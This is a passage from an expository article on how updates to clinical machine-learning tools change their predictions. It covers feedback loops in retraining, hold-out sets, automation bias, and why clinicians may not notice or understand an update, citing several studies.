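Between one version and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped, including those that became correct. If accuracy stays the same, half of all flips are from correct to wrong, so a 7% flip rate would mean that about 3.5% of predictions became newly wrong. Any two models that performed almost as well as the best one disagreed on far more predictions, roughly 20% to 32%. Choosing a different one of these models could have changed more patients' results than an update did.

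Flips were more common for older children, girls and children from households with lower income or less education. For instance, 5.4% of lower-income participants had more than a fifth of their predictions flip between versions, compared with 3.6% of higher-income participants. With 496 participants, differences of one or two percentage points amount to a few children, so they don't prove the pattern but are a reason to check for it elsewhere.

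Bilionis and colleagues also let the tool abstain from predicting when a patient's data were too unlike anything in the training set. In several datasets, many of the patients affected were those whose predictions had been unstable, and performance on the remaining cases generally improved. But the tool also abstained unevenly, withholding more than a tenth of its weekly predictions for 8.4% of lower-income participants and 5.3% of higher-income ones. (The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether this was more common among men or women.) Clinicians would have to assess patients without the tool's help when it abstained.

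The best AUROC in this study was only 0.65. A stronger model could have a quite different flip rate, but keeping older cases would plausibly also help other tools whose patients have not changed completely.

### When a tool changes the outcomes it learns from

Retraining relies on records of what happened to earlier patients. Once clinicians act on a tool's output, those records also reflect the tool's influence.

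Suppose 40 of 100 patients with the same findings would deteriorate under ordinary care. The tool correctly gives each a risk of 40%, above its alert threshold of 35%. Clinicians respond to the alerts and prevent ten deteriorations, so the records show only 30. A model retrained on these records gives the next such patient a risk of 30% and raises no alert. If clinicians were relying on the alert to decide who needed extra care, 40 in 100 such patients will deteriorate again. Recalibrating the tool on the same records would cause the same harm.

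In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) attribute the resulting miscalibration to the old score, which has become one of the causes of the outcome. The 30% estimate is correct for patients whose doctors have seen the alert, but wrong for deciding whether a patient needs extra care in the first place.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems (*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, 2022). In one simulation, they trained a model on one period's records to predict death after admission to intensive care. They then simulated its use in the next period, assuming that 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death. Finally, they retrained it on the altered records, with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

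After one retraining, the model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when its warnings had no effect on the records. Specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so the tool would wrongly flag 73 of every 100 patients who would survive, rather than 56. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are relative losses, and the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the upper end.

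Specificity fell surprisingly little further when warnings prevented more deaths. Across all the retrainings, it averaged 0.60 when the model had no influence on the records, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and 0.41 when half of them did. One possible reason is that the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe came to harm because staff relied on it. More intensive care patients survive than die, so even 1% can alter many records, and some of the drop in specificity may come from those changes rather than from prevented deaths.

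A tool can also distort the data used to train other tools. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues first used a model to warn of acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The second model's AUROC was only slightly lower, 0.83 instead of 0.86, but its specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. Even the first version of a tool can therefore have this problem if an older tool was already influencing care.

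Evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and chart review. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them and were more likely to take further action when they agreed, so many alerts had little chance of changing an outcome. The team then simulated retraining, and the scenario closest to the hospital's wards assumed that an alert had a 10% chance of averting the outcome.

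Colacci and colleagues estimate that each retraining would change AUROC by less than 2%, although the effect adds up over successive updates. This change is much smaller than the loss in the intensive care simulation, even with a higher assumed rate of success. Because they based their assumptions on how clinicians actually responded, their estimate is better for a ward tool of this kind. However, it comes from one tool at one hospital, and the retraining was simulated.

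### Errors that confirm themselves

Wrong predictions can corrupt the records as well. Suppose a tool wrongly labels an intensive care patient as terminally ill, and doctors move the patient to palliative care, where the patient dies. The prediction now looks correct in the records, and a model retrained on them will give similar patients a higher risk of death. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. These errors make a retrained model overestimate risk, which is the opposite of the effect averted deaths can have. The tool may even seem to improve when judged by the recorded outcomes.

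A shadow run can't reveal the problem, because it gives clinicians nothing to act on. Adam and colleagues therefore simulated yearly updates of a model that predicts death within 48 hours. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. In practice, doctors override some predictions. When only a random half of the errors took effect in the simulation, the model deteriorated considerably less than one whose threshold had been set to produce half as many errors. Clinicians who question a tool's output may therefore protect its later versions as well as their own patients.

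How much the model deteriorated also depended on the threshold and the type of model. A threshold that maximised the model's initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of patients who would have survived. A higher threshold, which wrongly flagged 9% of them, gave a better AUROC in most later years. When the initial false alarm rate was 20%, a large neural network deteriorated faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false outcomes more closely. When the rate was 10%, model size had no clear effect.

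How often developers update a model matters mainly if they discard old data. In a test on income data, frequent small updates were no worse than occasional large ones as long as the original records stayed in the training set. With a rolling window, which drops older records, frequent updates did significantly more harm because false outcomes made up a growing share of the remaining data. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, similarly reports that online learning was more vulnerable to such feedback than refitting on all the data. These results are a strong argument for keeping a large set of records from before the tool came into use, even though those records gradually go out of date.

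Removing the corrupted records is difficult because they look like any others. Adam and colleagues tried several methods for finding them, and on a credit dataset none did better than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was to leave out every new patient the tool had flagged. Vaid and colleagues similarly dropped patients whose care had followed a prediction, but this did not fully restore specificity.

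Dropping treated patients from the data also leaves disproportionately those with low predicted risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues make this point about monitoring a tool only on untreated patients. A model retrained on the remaining patients would have few examples of those for whom its advice matters most.

### Keeping some patients outside the tool's influence

A hold-out set avoids this imbalance. The hospital or health service picks a group of patients whose doctors do not receive the tool's scores, and developers retrain the model only on that group. The group includes patients at every level of risk, and the tool has not affected their outcomes. These patients can receive the same treatments as anyone else, but their doctors decide who needs treatment without the score.

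In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets may be the only workable way to update many clinical models safely. The main alternative is to build a statistical model of how each score affected treatment and outcome. That requires a record of every intervention that followed a score, which most health services don't have. Doctors also often can't say how much a score influenced them.

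The ethical problem with a hold-out set is that its patients give up a benefit so that later patients get more accurate scores. In a randomised trial, doctors can justify assigning treatments at random because they don't know which is better. They no longer have that justification once a tool has proved useful, and if the tool isn't useful, there is no reason to keep updating it.

The drawbacks of leaving some patients without a score depend on how the health service selects them. A simple random sample gives the most reliable data, but only if nobody asks for consent, since those who agree would probably differ from those who refuse. Patients who weren't asked might reasonably expect their doctor to have a score that nobody calculated. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but it makes the sample less representative, and the model may work badly for under-represented groups. Choosing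 whole hospitals or regions at random gives patients in the same place the same care, but it creates differences between places.

Chislett and colleagues compare two tools to show where a hold-out set might be acceptable. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates each month how likely people are to need emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners treat the score as one consideration among many, and a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. Epic's sepsis model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital, where a missed warning could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out set for the sepsis model, even with consent, because patients that ill cannot give it freely.

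Their objection is strongest if the sepsis alerts help patients. If nobody has shown that they do, withholding alerts at random would be closer to an ordinary trial and could show whether the tool works. Researchers in Wales did something similar with a score for emergency admissions, randomising when it was introduced. If the alerts do help, a hospital without a hold-out set must either keep an ageing model or retrain it on records that the alerts have altered.

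## Why clinicians may not notice that a tool has changed

When a developer retrains a model, the new version goes to clinicians who formed their habits on the old one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who decides which patients should join a costly support programme after they leave hospital. She uses a tool that predicts readmission with 95% accuracy, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

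A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, and the old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients. She distrusts it on those patients, so she checks its advice and catches every error. The new version makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, for whom she accepts its advice without checking. She therefore makes 20 errors with the new version, compared with none with the old one. No real doctor catches every error, and few updates would move all of a tool's errors at once, but her patients could still be worse off with less extreme numbers.

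The argument that she won't notice has five steps:

1. Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a tool.
2. An update can change which patients the tool gets wrong while the screen looks the same.
3. Clinicians rarely see the old and new outputs for the same patient side by side.
4. They find out what happened to the patient late, or never.
5. They therefore go on trusting the tool where they trusted it before.

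### Learning when to trust a tool

A user's mental model of a tool is their learned expectation of when it will be right and when it will err. Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how updates affect mental models. Each player worked with an AI named Marvin to judge in turn whether each of 150 objects was defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

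Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares, and press "compute" for those. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, its errors stayed on the same kinds of object. For a "compatible" group, it made errors on only some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For an "incompatible" group, it began to make errors on objects it had previously got right.

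Players in the incompatible group scored lower than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. Compatible updates raised scores. The incompatible update disrupted play for a while, but performance stabilised as players learned the new pattern.

Under the game's payment rules, a player with an outdated mental model of Marvin can earn less than a player with none. Suppose Marvin used to be wrong on 20 of every 100 objects and, after an update, is wrong on a different 15. A player who still avoids his answers on the original 20 accepts the other 80, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, down from 320 before the update. A newcomer who accepts every answer earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

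The players were online workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, not clinicians, and the effect could be larger or smaller in medicine. It could be larger because players learned the right answer after every object, which let them recover from the update, and clinicians often don't get that feedback. Hatherley argues that patients could be at risk while users relearn how a tool behaves. The effect could be smaller because a clinician can examine the patient, while players had no knowledge of their own to check Marvin's answer against.

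Clinicians form expectations about how a tool behaves. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with 15 clinicians who respond to alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One of them often disagreed with the sepsis flag and couldn't recall ever catching a new case because of it. Someone with that experience might keep dismissing the flag after an update had made it much better. Clinicians with an outdated mental model of a tool can therefore miss out on an improvement as well as overlook a new error.

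### One output for each patient

Some updates change a tool's errors only slightly. Fibresolve's second version gave a different result for ten of 300 patients and introduced only two new errors, so its users had little to notice. They would have had trouble noticing a larger change too, because a clinician normally sees only the current version's result.

In Hatherley's example, a tool gives a doctor different diagnoses for two patients with the same findings. Real patients rarely match so closely, and the doctor would also have to remember the tool's diagnosis for the first patient, perhaps from months before.

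Tools that rescore the same patient throughout a hospital stay are a partial exception. If a hospital switches versions overnight, a patient's predicted risk might jump from 20% to 35% by morning. But it would also jump if the patient had got worse, and a clinician has good reason to assume this happened.

Even specialists can struggle to work out what a tool did in the past. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which followed written rules rather than using machine learning. One alert, which reminded doctors to order a lead test if a two-year-old had no recent result, had stopped appearing. The log where staff were supposed to record every change to the rule had no entry since 2006, and a software fault had left the automatic log incomplete.

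The team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. Someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the alert could never appear.

### How many alerts it takes to see a difference

Clinicians could still discover that a tool has changed if they learned what happened to their patients. Sometimes they learn this within hours. But if a screening tool misses a woman's cancer, she may have no symptoms for years, and a patient who needs to be readmitted may go to a different hospital.

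Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret. If the doctor in the readmission example enrols a patient in the support programme and the patient stays well, she can't tell whether the programme worked or the patient would have stayed well without it. She therefore can't tell whether the prediction was right.

Even if a clinician learned the outcome of every alert, she might not notice the change. Suppose a tool sends 20 alerts a week, and after an update its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, falls from 30% to 20%. In an average week, four alerts are now correct instead of six. Chance alone often produces differences of that size. Without the fall, about 24% of weeks would have four or fewer correct alerts, and after it, about 20% of weeks would still have six or more.

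A standard formula gives the number of alerts needed in each period, before and after the update, to detect the difference reliably:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old rate (0.30), p₂ is the new rate (0.20) and p̄ is their average (0.25). Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The top of the fraction is (1.200 + 0.512)², or about 2.93, and the bottom is 0.01. The comparison therefore needs about 293 alerts from before the update and 293 from after it. At 20 alerts a week, collecting the second set takes about 15 weeks.

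The time needed changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Alerts needed after the update | Time at 20 alerts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 30% to 20% | 293 | 15 weeks |
| Same fall, but outcomes known for only half the alerts | 586 | 29 weeks |
| Fall from 30% to 25% | 1,251 | 63 weeks |
| Fall from 30% to 20%, with the old rate known exactly from long records | 152 | 8 weeks |

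These figures apply only if someone counts every alert on the ward. A clinician who receives two of the 20 alerts each week would need nearly three years to see 293 alerts. Clinicians can become suspicious on weaker evidence than a statistical test requires, but then they will also often suspect a tool that hasn't changed.

*From model failure to system harm* describes how the positive predictive value of a model in national use at the US Veterans Health Administration fell over time as its false positives increased.

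Counting correct alerts would also miss some kinds of change. If a new version stops flagging certain patients, there are no alerts about them to count. In the readmission example, counting every prediction would show an overall improvement, because the new version fixed more errors on younger patients than it makes on elderly ones. The doctor would have to count elderly patients separately. With 20 errors among 400 elderly patients, and two elderly patients leaving her care each week, she would see a wrong prediction about once every ten weeks.

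### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Clinicians with an outdated mental model of a tool could still catch its new errors by judging every output on its merits. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it, suggests that they catch only some of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure this bias, which is to count the cases in which a wrong output leads a person to abandon a correct first judgement.

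An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closest to simulating a tool that goes wrong after an update. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

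When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but even they were wrong more often than right. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that early accuracy contributed to the drop. The suggestions were also simulated, and radiologists might treat a tool they use every day differently.

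General training in the faults of AI does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

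Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, this gap would be about 29 points in the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

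An update's new errors may also follow a pattern, as they do in the readmission example. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions on their own, then saw an AI tool's answers with sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a doctor had been right and the tool was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times.

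The doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the tool's sources supported its wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Still, the results suggest that clinicians resist wrong advice much better when something on the screen looks wrong. If an update changes which cases a tool gets wrong but not how its output looks, clinicians won't have that clue.

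The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. The studies differed in their tasks, participants and ways of showing the AI's output, so no single figure describes how much clinicians defer to AI.

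Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 doctors with AI training who used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

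The trial tested the overall accuracy figure and the ratings for each case together, so it can't show which of them helped. The difference could matter after an update. In the readmission example, the overall figure would rise from 95% to 98%, which might make the doctor more confident when she needs a warning about elderly patients.

Only the mammography experiment gave people a run of correct advice before the errors began. The others measured whether people catch wrong advice, not whether they notice that a tool has changed. In the experiments with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the suggestions in the test cases were wrong, far more than a routine update would probably introduce. Clinicians might be more forgiving of rare errors, and so catch fewer of them, but these experiments didn't test that.

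Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that a user's mental model of a system can remain based on an earlier version, because nothing guarantees that the mental model changes when the system does. They add that a clinician in acute care may have no realistic chance to read a notice about the update. Their argument is philosophical rather than a measurement, but the experiments make it plausible.

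### What staff do notice

There is also good evidence that clinicians notice when a tool goes wrong, especially if it starts sending far more alerts. During one faulty software upgrade at Brigham and Women's, a reminder about chlamydia screening appeared 5,950 times when Wright and colleagues would have expected 332. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately, just as the nurses at Michigan complained about sepsis alerts early in the pandemic.

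A change in the number of alerts is much easier to notice than a change in their accuracy. If a tool sends an average of 20 alerts a week and they arrive independently, most weeks will bring between about 11 and 29. A doubling to 40 would therefore stand out within a week, even if nobody knew the patients' outcomes. With the same tool, it would take 15 weeks to detect a fall in positive predictive value from 30% to 20%.

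Missing alerts are another matter. The lead test reminder malfunctioned for 850 days, during which about 177,000 alerts failed to appear. (The number of children was much smaller, because the software could repeat an alert each time someone opened the chart.)

Another reminder at the hospital prompted doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the reminder's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered the reminder, so the reminders disappeared gradually as patients with the new code replaced them. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

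The faults lasted for years even though doctors could have worked out from these simple rules when a reminder should appear. Users of a machine learning tool usually can't predict which patients it should flag, so a missing alert is probably harder to spot. But a missing warning about a patient who then collapses may attract more attention than a missing reminder about a routine test.

Clinicians can also find errors that counting alerts would miss. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the comments staff typed when they dismissed alerts at Partners HealthCare, the group that includes Brigham and Women's. Of the 282 rules that had produced alerts, 120 had at least ten comments. The comments showed that 62 of those 120 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement, together more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

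One alert warned that patients on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A clinician objected that the patient's potassium level was 4.3, which is normal. The rule was reacting to any result the laboratory had entered as text, such as a note that the sample was damaged. Correcting the rule cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Aaron and colleagues point out that clinicians' comments can also reveal a rule that has been wrong since the hospital introduced it. Such a rule may produce a steady number of alerts, so a monitor that looks for changes in that number would not detect it.

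Ranking rules by the share of their comments that showed signs of annoyance, such as certain words and punctuation, put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A random order would have put 12 or 13 there, and ranking rules by how often staff commented on them did no better than chance.

These clinicians could compare the alert with a fact in the patient's chart, but nothing in the chart would show that a predicted sepsis risk of 40% should have been 24%. Clinicians may still disagree with such a prediction, as they did with 34 of the 100 CHARTwatch alerts in Toronto, but they can't easily tell whether the tool has changed, whether it was always wrong about such patients, or whether they are wrong themselves.

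Clinicians' observations also have to reach someone who can act on them. The comments that Aaron and colleagues studied had not gone to the team that maintained the alerts. Partners now sends that team a daily email with all of the previous day's comments. Wright and colleagues found that clinicians often knew about faults while software developers and the hospital's safety leaders mostly did not. When an alert about drugs that prevent blood clots developed a fault, users reported it almost immediately, but staff still took several weeks to find and fix the cause.

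Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's computer systems. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction in their alerts, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts were performing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey could include only malfunctions that somebody eventually found. Still, it suggests that hospitals rely heavily on clinicians to notice problems.

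A database search found no field study of whether clinicians noticed a real update to an AI tool, though one may exist. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* comes close, because radiologists could mark whether they agreed with the AI's output while its developer was updating the model. But radiologists might agree less often without realising that the version had changed, or notice a change and still agree. Falling acceptance of alerts doesn't necessarily mean clinicians noticed a change either, since *From model failure to system harm* notes that they accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A more direct test would be to ask clinicians, some weeks after an update, whether the tool had changed and for which patients, and to ask the same questions at a hospital where it had stayed the same.

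## Why knowing about an update is not the same as understanding it

Suppose the hospital in the readmission example tells the doctor the date of the update and the tool's new accuracy, 98%. The next morning the tool predicts that an 81-year-old man will not be readmitted, and she is fairly sure the old version would have flagged him. She knows the tool has changed, but she can't tell whether this prediction is an improvement or a new error.

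### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque to people who can't work out important facts about it from the information available to them. Hatherley takes two definitions of opacity from Søgaard and adds a third.

Training opacity means that experts who inspect a model can't say how its training data produced its weights. Inference opacity means they can't say why the model gives output y for input x. A neural network may have millions of weights, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Update opacity means they can't say why the current version gives output y for input x when an earlier version gave z.

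Hatherley classifies update opacity as a kind of inference opacity that involves two versions instead of one. But it also resembles training opacity, because to explain the prediction for the 81-year-old fully, someone would have to say which part of the decision rule changed and why the new records changed it.

Software that explains a model's outputs doesn't show how an update changed the model, because it tests only the current version. Much of it works by slightly altering a patient's data and recording how the output changes. It might then list the findings that contributed most to a risk score, or produce a saliency map, an overlay marking the most influential parts of a scan.

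Suppose a sepsis tool now gives a patient a risk of 24%, and the old version would have given 40%. The first column below shows how the software divides the 24 points among the patient's findings. The other two columns show different ways the old version could have reached 40%.

| | Current version | Old version, if the update changed lactate | Old version, if the update changed age |
|---|---|---|---|
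| Starting risk | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lactate (a blood test) | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Heart rate | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Age | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 24 | 40 | 40 |

If the update reduced the influence of lactate, a doctor should expect lower predicted risks for patients with high lactate at any age. If it reduced the influence of age, she should expect lower predicted risks for older patients. The maker may instead have only recalibrated the tool because sepsis had become rarer, which would lower everyone's predicted risk. The current version's explanation fits all three possibilities.

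Counterfactual explanations have the same limit. They show how the patient's data would have to differ for the output to change, for example that a lower lactate result would have prevented the alert. Because they vary the data and keep the model fixed, they don't show how an update changed the output for the same data.

### From opacity to errors in care

Hatherley argues from update opacity to a risk for patients. The argument has five premises:

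1. Tools lose accuracy as their data shift, so makers have to update them.
2. An update changes the output for some patients, and the new output isn't always better.
3. Clinicians can't simply obey the tool, because often nobody knows whether the tool or the clinician is more reliable. They have to weigh its output against their own judgement.
4. When two versions disagree, clinicians also have to weigh one version against the other, and to do that they need to know why the output changed.
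5. Update opacity prevents them from knowing.

Clinicians will therefore make avoidable errors. Some will follow the new version because they are mentally exhausted. Others will take longer to adjust their mental model of the tool because they don't know how its reasoning has changed.

Philosophers use the term "reconciliation problem" for the difficulty of weighing one's own judgement against an opaque tool's output. Suppose a specialist and the tool recommend different treatments on the same evidence. If the tool were a colleague, the specialist could ask for reasons, and they might find that one of them had overlooked something.

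When a clinician disagrees with an AI tool, an update makes it harder for her to judge which of them is right. If the old version would have agreed with her, she could count that as support for her view, or as a sign that she is making the same mistake the maker has just corrected in the tool. She can't choose between these readings without knowing more about the update.

There is good evidence that updates introduce new errors, even when they improve a tool overall. Many models need correction, but some stay accurate for years, so the claim that makers have to update is too general.

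The step from disagreement to a need for reasons is weaker. Clinicians rarely see two versions' outputs for the same patient, so they will seldom have an explicit disagreement to resolve. Hatherley also cites no experiment showing that people adjust more slowly without an explanation. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game recovered from an incompatible update without one, though they had immediate feedback. A doctor also might not need reasons if she knew which version was usually right.

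### Whether reliability is enough

According to a view called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in accepting the output of a demonstrably reliable system without understanding how it works. On this view, a doctor doesn't need to know what changed in an updated tool to decide whether to follow it. She should follow it if tests show that it is more reliable than she is, and shouldn't if they show that it is less reliable.

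Hatherley replies that reliability depends on which patients one counts. A tool might do better than doctors in the whole population but worse in the local community, or among people with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to another. In the readmission example, the two versions disagree on 70 of the 1,000 patients, and the new one is right about 50 of them, or 71%. But the new version is wrong in every disagreement about an elderly patient, because the old version made no errors on elderly patients.

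This shows that the doctor needs more than an overall accuracy figure, but not that she needs an explanation. If she had the figure for elderly patients, she would know to side with the old version whenever the two versions disagreed about an elderly patient, even without knowing why the new version had changed.

That figure is usually hard to get. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on only ten of 300 patients. The new version was right about eight of the ten, but with so few patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Dividing the ten by age or sex would leave very few patients in each group.

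The same arithmetic applies to the common assumption that the newest version is the best. For a tool with a yes-or-no output, the new version is right in more than half of its disagreements with the old one if and only if it is more accurate overall. So the assumption is a reasonable default if the maker has tested both versions on similar patients and the new one did better.

It can still be a weak default. In the earlier example of an update that raised accuracy from 90% to 92%, the new version corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. A doctor who always sided with it would be wrong in 40% of disagreements. (When a tool chooses among many diagnoses, both versions can be wrong.)

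### Doctors and guidelines change too

Critics could accuse Hatherley of a double standard, because hospitals don't treat comparable changes in human advice as a special danger. A specialist may give different advice about two similar patients a year apart without mentioning that she has changed her mind. Committees revise guidelines for diabetes and cancer frequently, and many doctors follow the revisions without knowing the reasons for them.

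Hatherley argues that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. Hatherley also gives several reasons to worry more about machine learning. Human experts can answer questions about a change in their advice, and their expertise is more stable than a model, whose outputs can change dramatically after a small update. Users are also prone to automation bias, and one tool can influence millions of decisions.

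The best of these reasons is that people can answer questions about their decisions, although the explanations they give sometimes had little to do with what they decided. Scale doesn't distinguish tools from guidelines, since a national guideline also affects millions of patients. But a doctor can compare the old and new guidelines to see what changed, even if nobody explains why, while users of a neural network usually have no such text to compare.

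Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, accept that clinicians already cope with tools that change and with equipment that differs between hospitals, but argue that tools that learn continuously may change too fast for clinicians to keep up. This difference would be serious if such tools were common, but for now most authorised tools are locked and have few reported updates. The lack of any visible sign of a change is currently a bigger problem than the pace of change.

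### One tool at two hospitals

Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish diachronic evolution, which is change in one tool over time, from synchronic variation, which is a difference between copies of a tool in use at the same time. For example, a doctor who travels between two hospitals may get diagnosis x from the copy at one and diagnosis y from the copy at the other.

Copies of the same clinical AI come to behave differently if each learns from its own hospital's records, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. Copies can also behave differently without any learning, when one hospital installs a new version before another or sets a different alert threshold.

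After an update at one hospital, the doctor who works at both has to replace her old mental model of the AI with a new one. If the two hospitals' copies diverge, she has to maintain two mental models and remember which applies where, although the name and the screen are the same. Diverging copies are easier to compare, though, because both still exist and someone can run the same case through each. After an update, this is possible only if the maker has kept the old version.

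If copies of a tool come to differ between hospitals, a good result at one no longer shows that the tool is safe at another. Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that regulators would have to monitor every copy separately, which could cost enough to discourage makers from developing such tools.

Makers could avoid the divergence with federated learning, in which hospitals train one shared model while each keeps its patients' data on its own computers. Every hospital would then get the same version, but hospitals would need suitable computers and a common data format. Any local software that converts records into that format could make the copies behave differently again.

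### Unequal care and consent

Local learning can make care fairer or less fair. A copy that adapts to one hospital's patients may serve minority groups better than a model whose training data included few of them. But one hospital's copy might develop a worse bias than another's, or stop improving while the others keep getting better.

A shared model may also work acceptably everywhere but do worse for a particular group than a model fitted to that group. Wu and colleagues' pneumothorax model, for instance, got better in Boston and worse in Maryland after retraining on Boston images. The two hospitals would have been better off with different versions, the retrained one in Boston and the original in Maryland. A model trained on both hospitals' images might have done well at both, but that would have to be tested for each group of patients.

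Hatherley and Sparrow are less concerned about fairness when a single tool changes over time, because they hope regulation will ensure improvement for everyone. Bilionis and colleagues' diabetes study gives some reason for doubt. Predictions flipped between versions more often for children from poorer households, although the differences were small.

In discussing consent, Hatherley and Sparrow distinguish tools that inform a decision from tools that help deliver treatment. Doctors don't normally tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation, so a decision-support tool that changes probably creates no new duty to ask for consent. Updates to the tool may still make it harder for a doctor to explain her recommendation and discuss it with the patient.

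If a learning system guides a surgical robot, a patient who returns for a second procedure may face different risks from those she accepted the first time. So may a patient who moves to another hospital with its own copy of the system. A standard information leaflet might not describe either patient's risks. The maker might not be able to supply the right details either, because that copy's weights have changed and nobody has tested it.

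### When learning from patients counts as research

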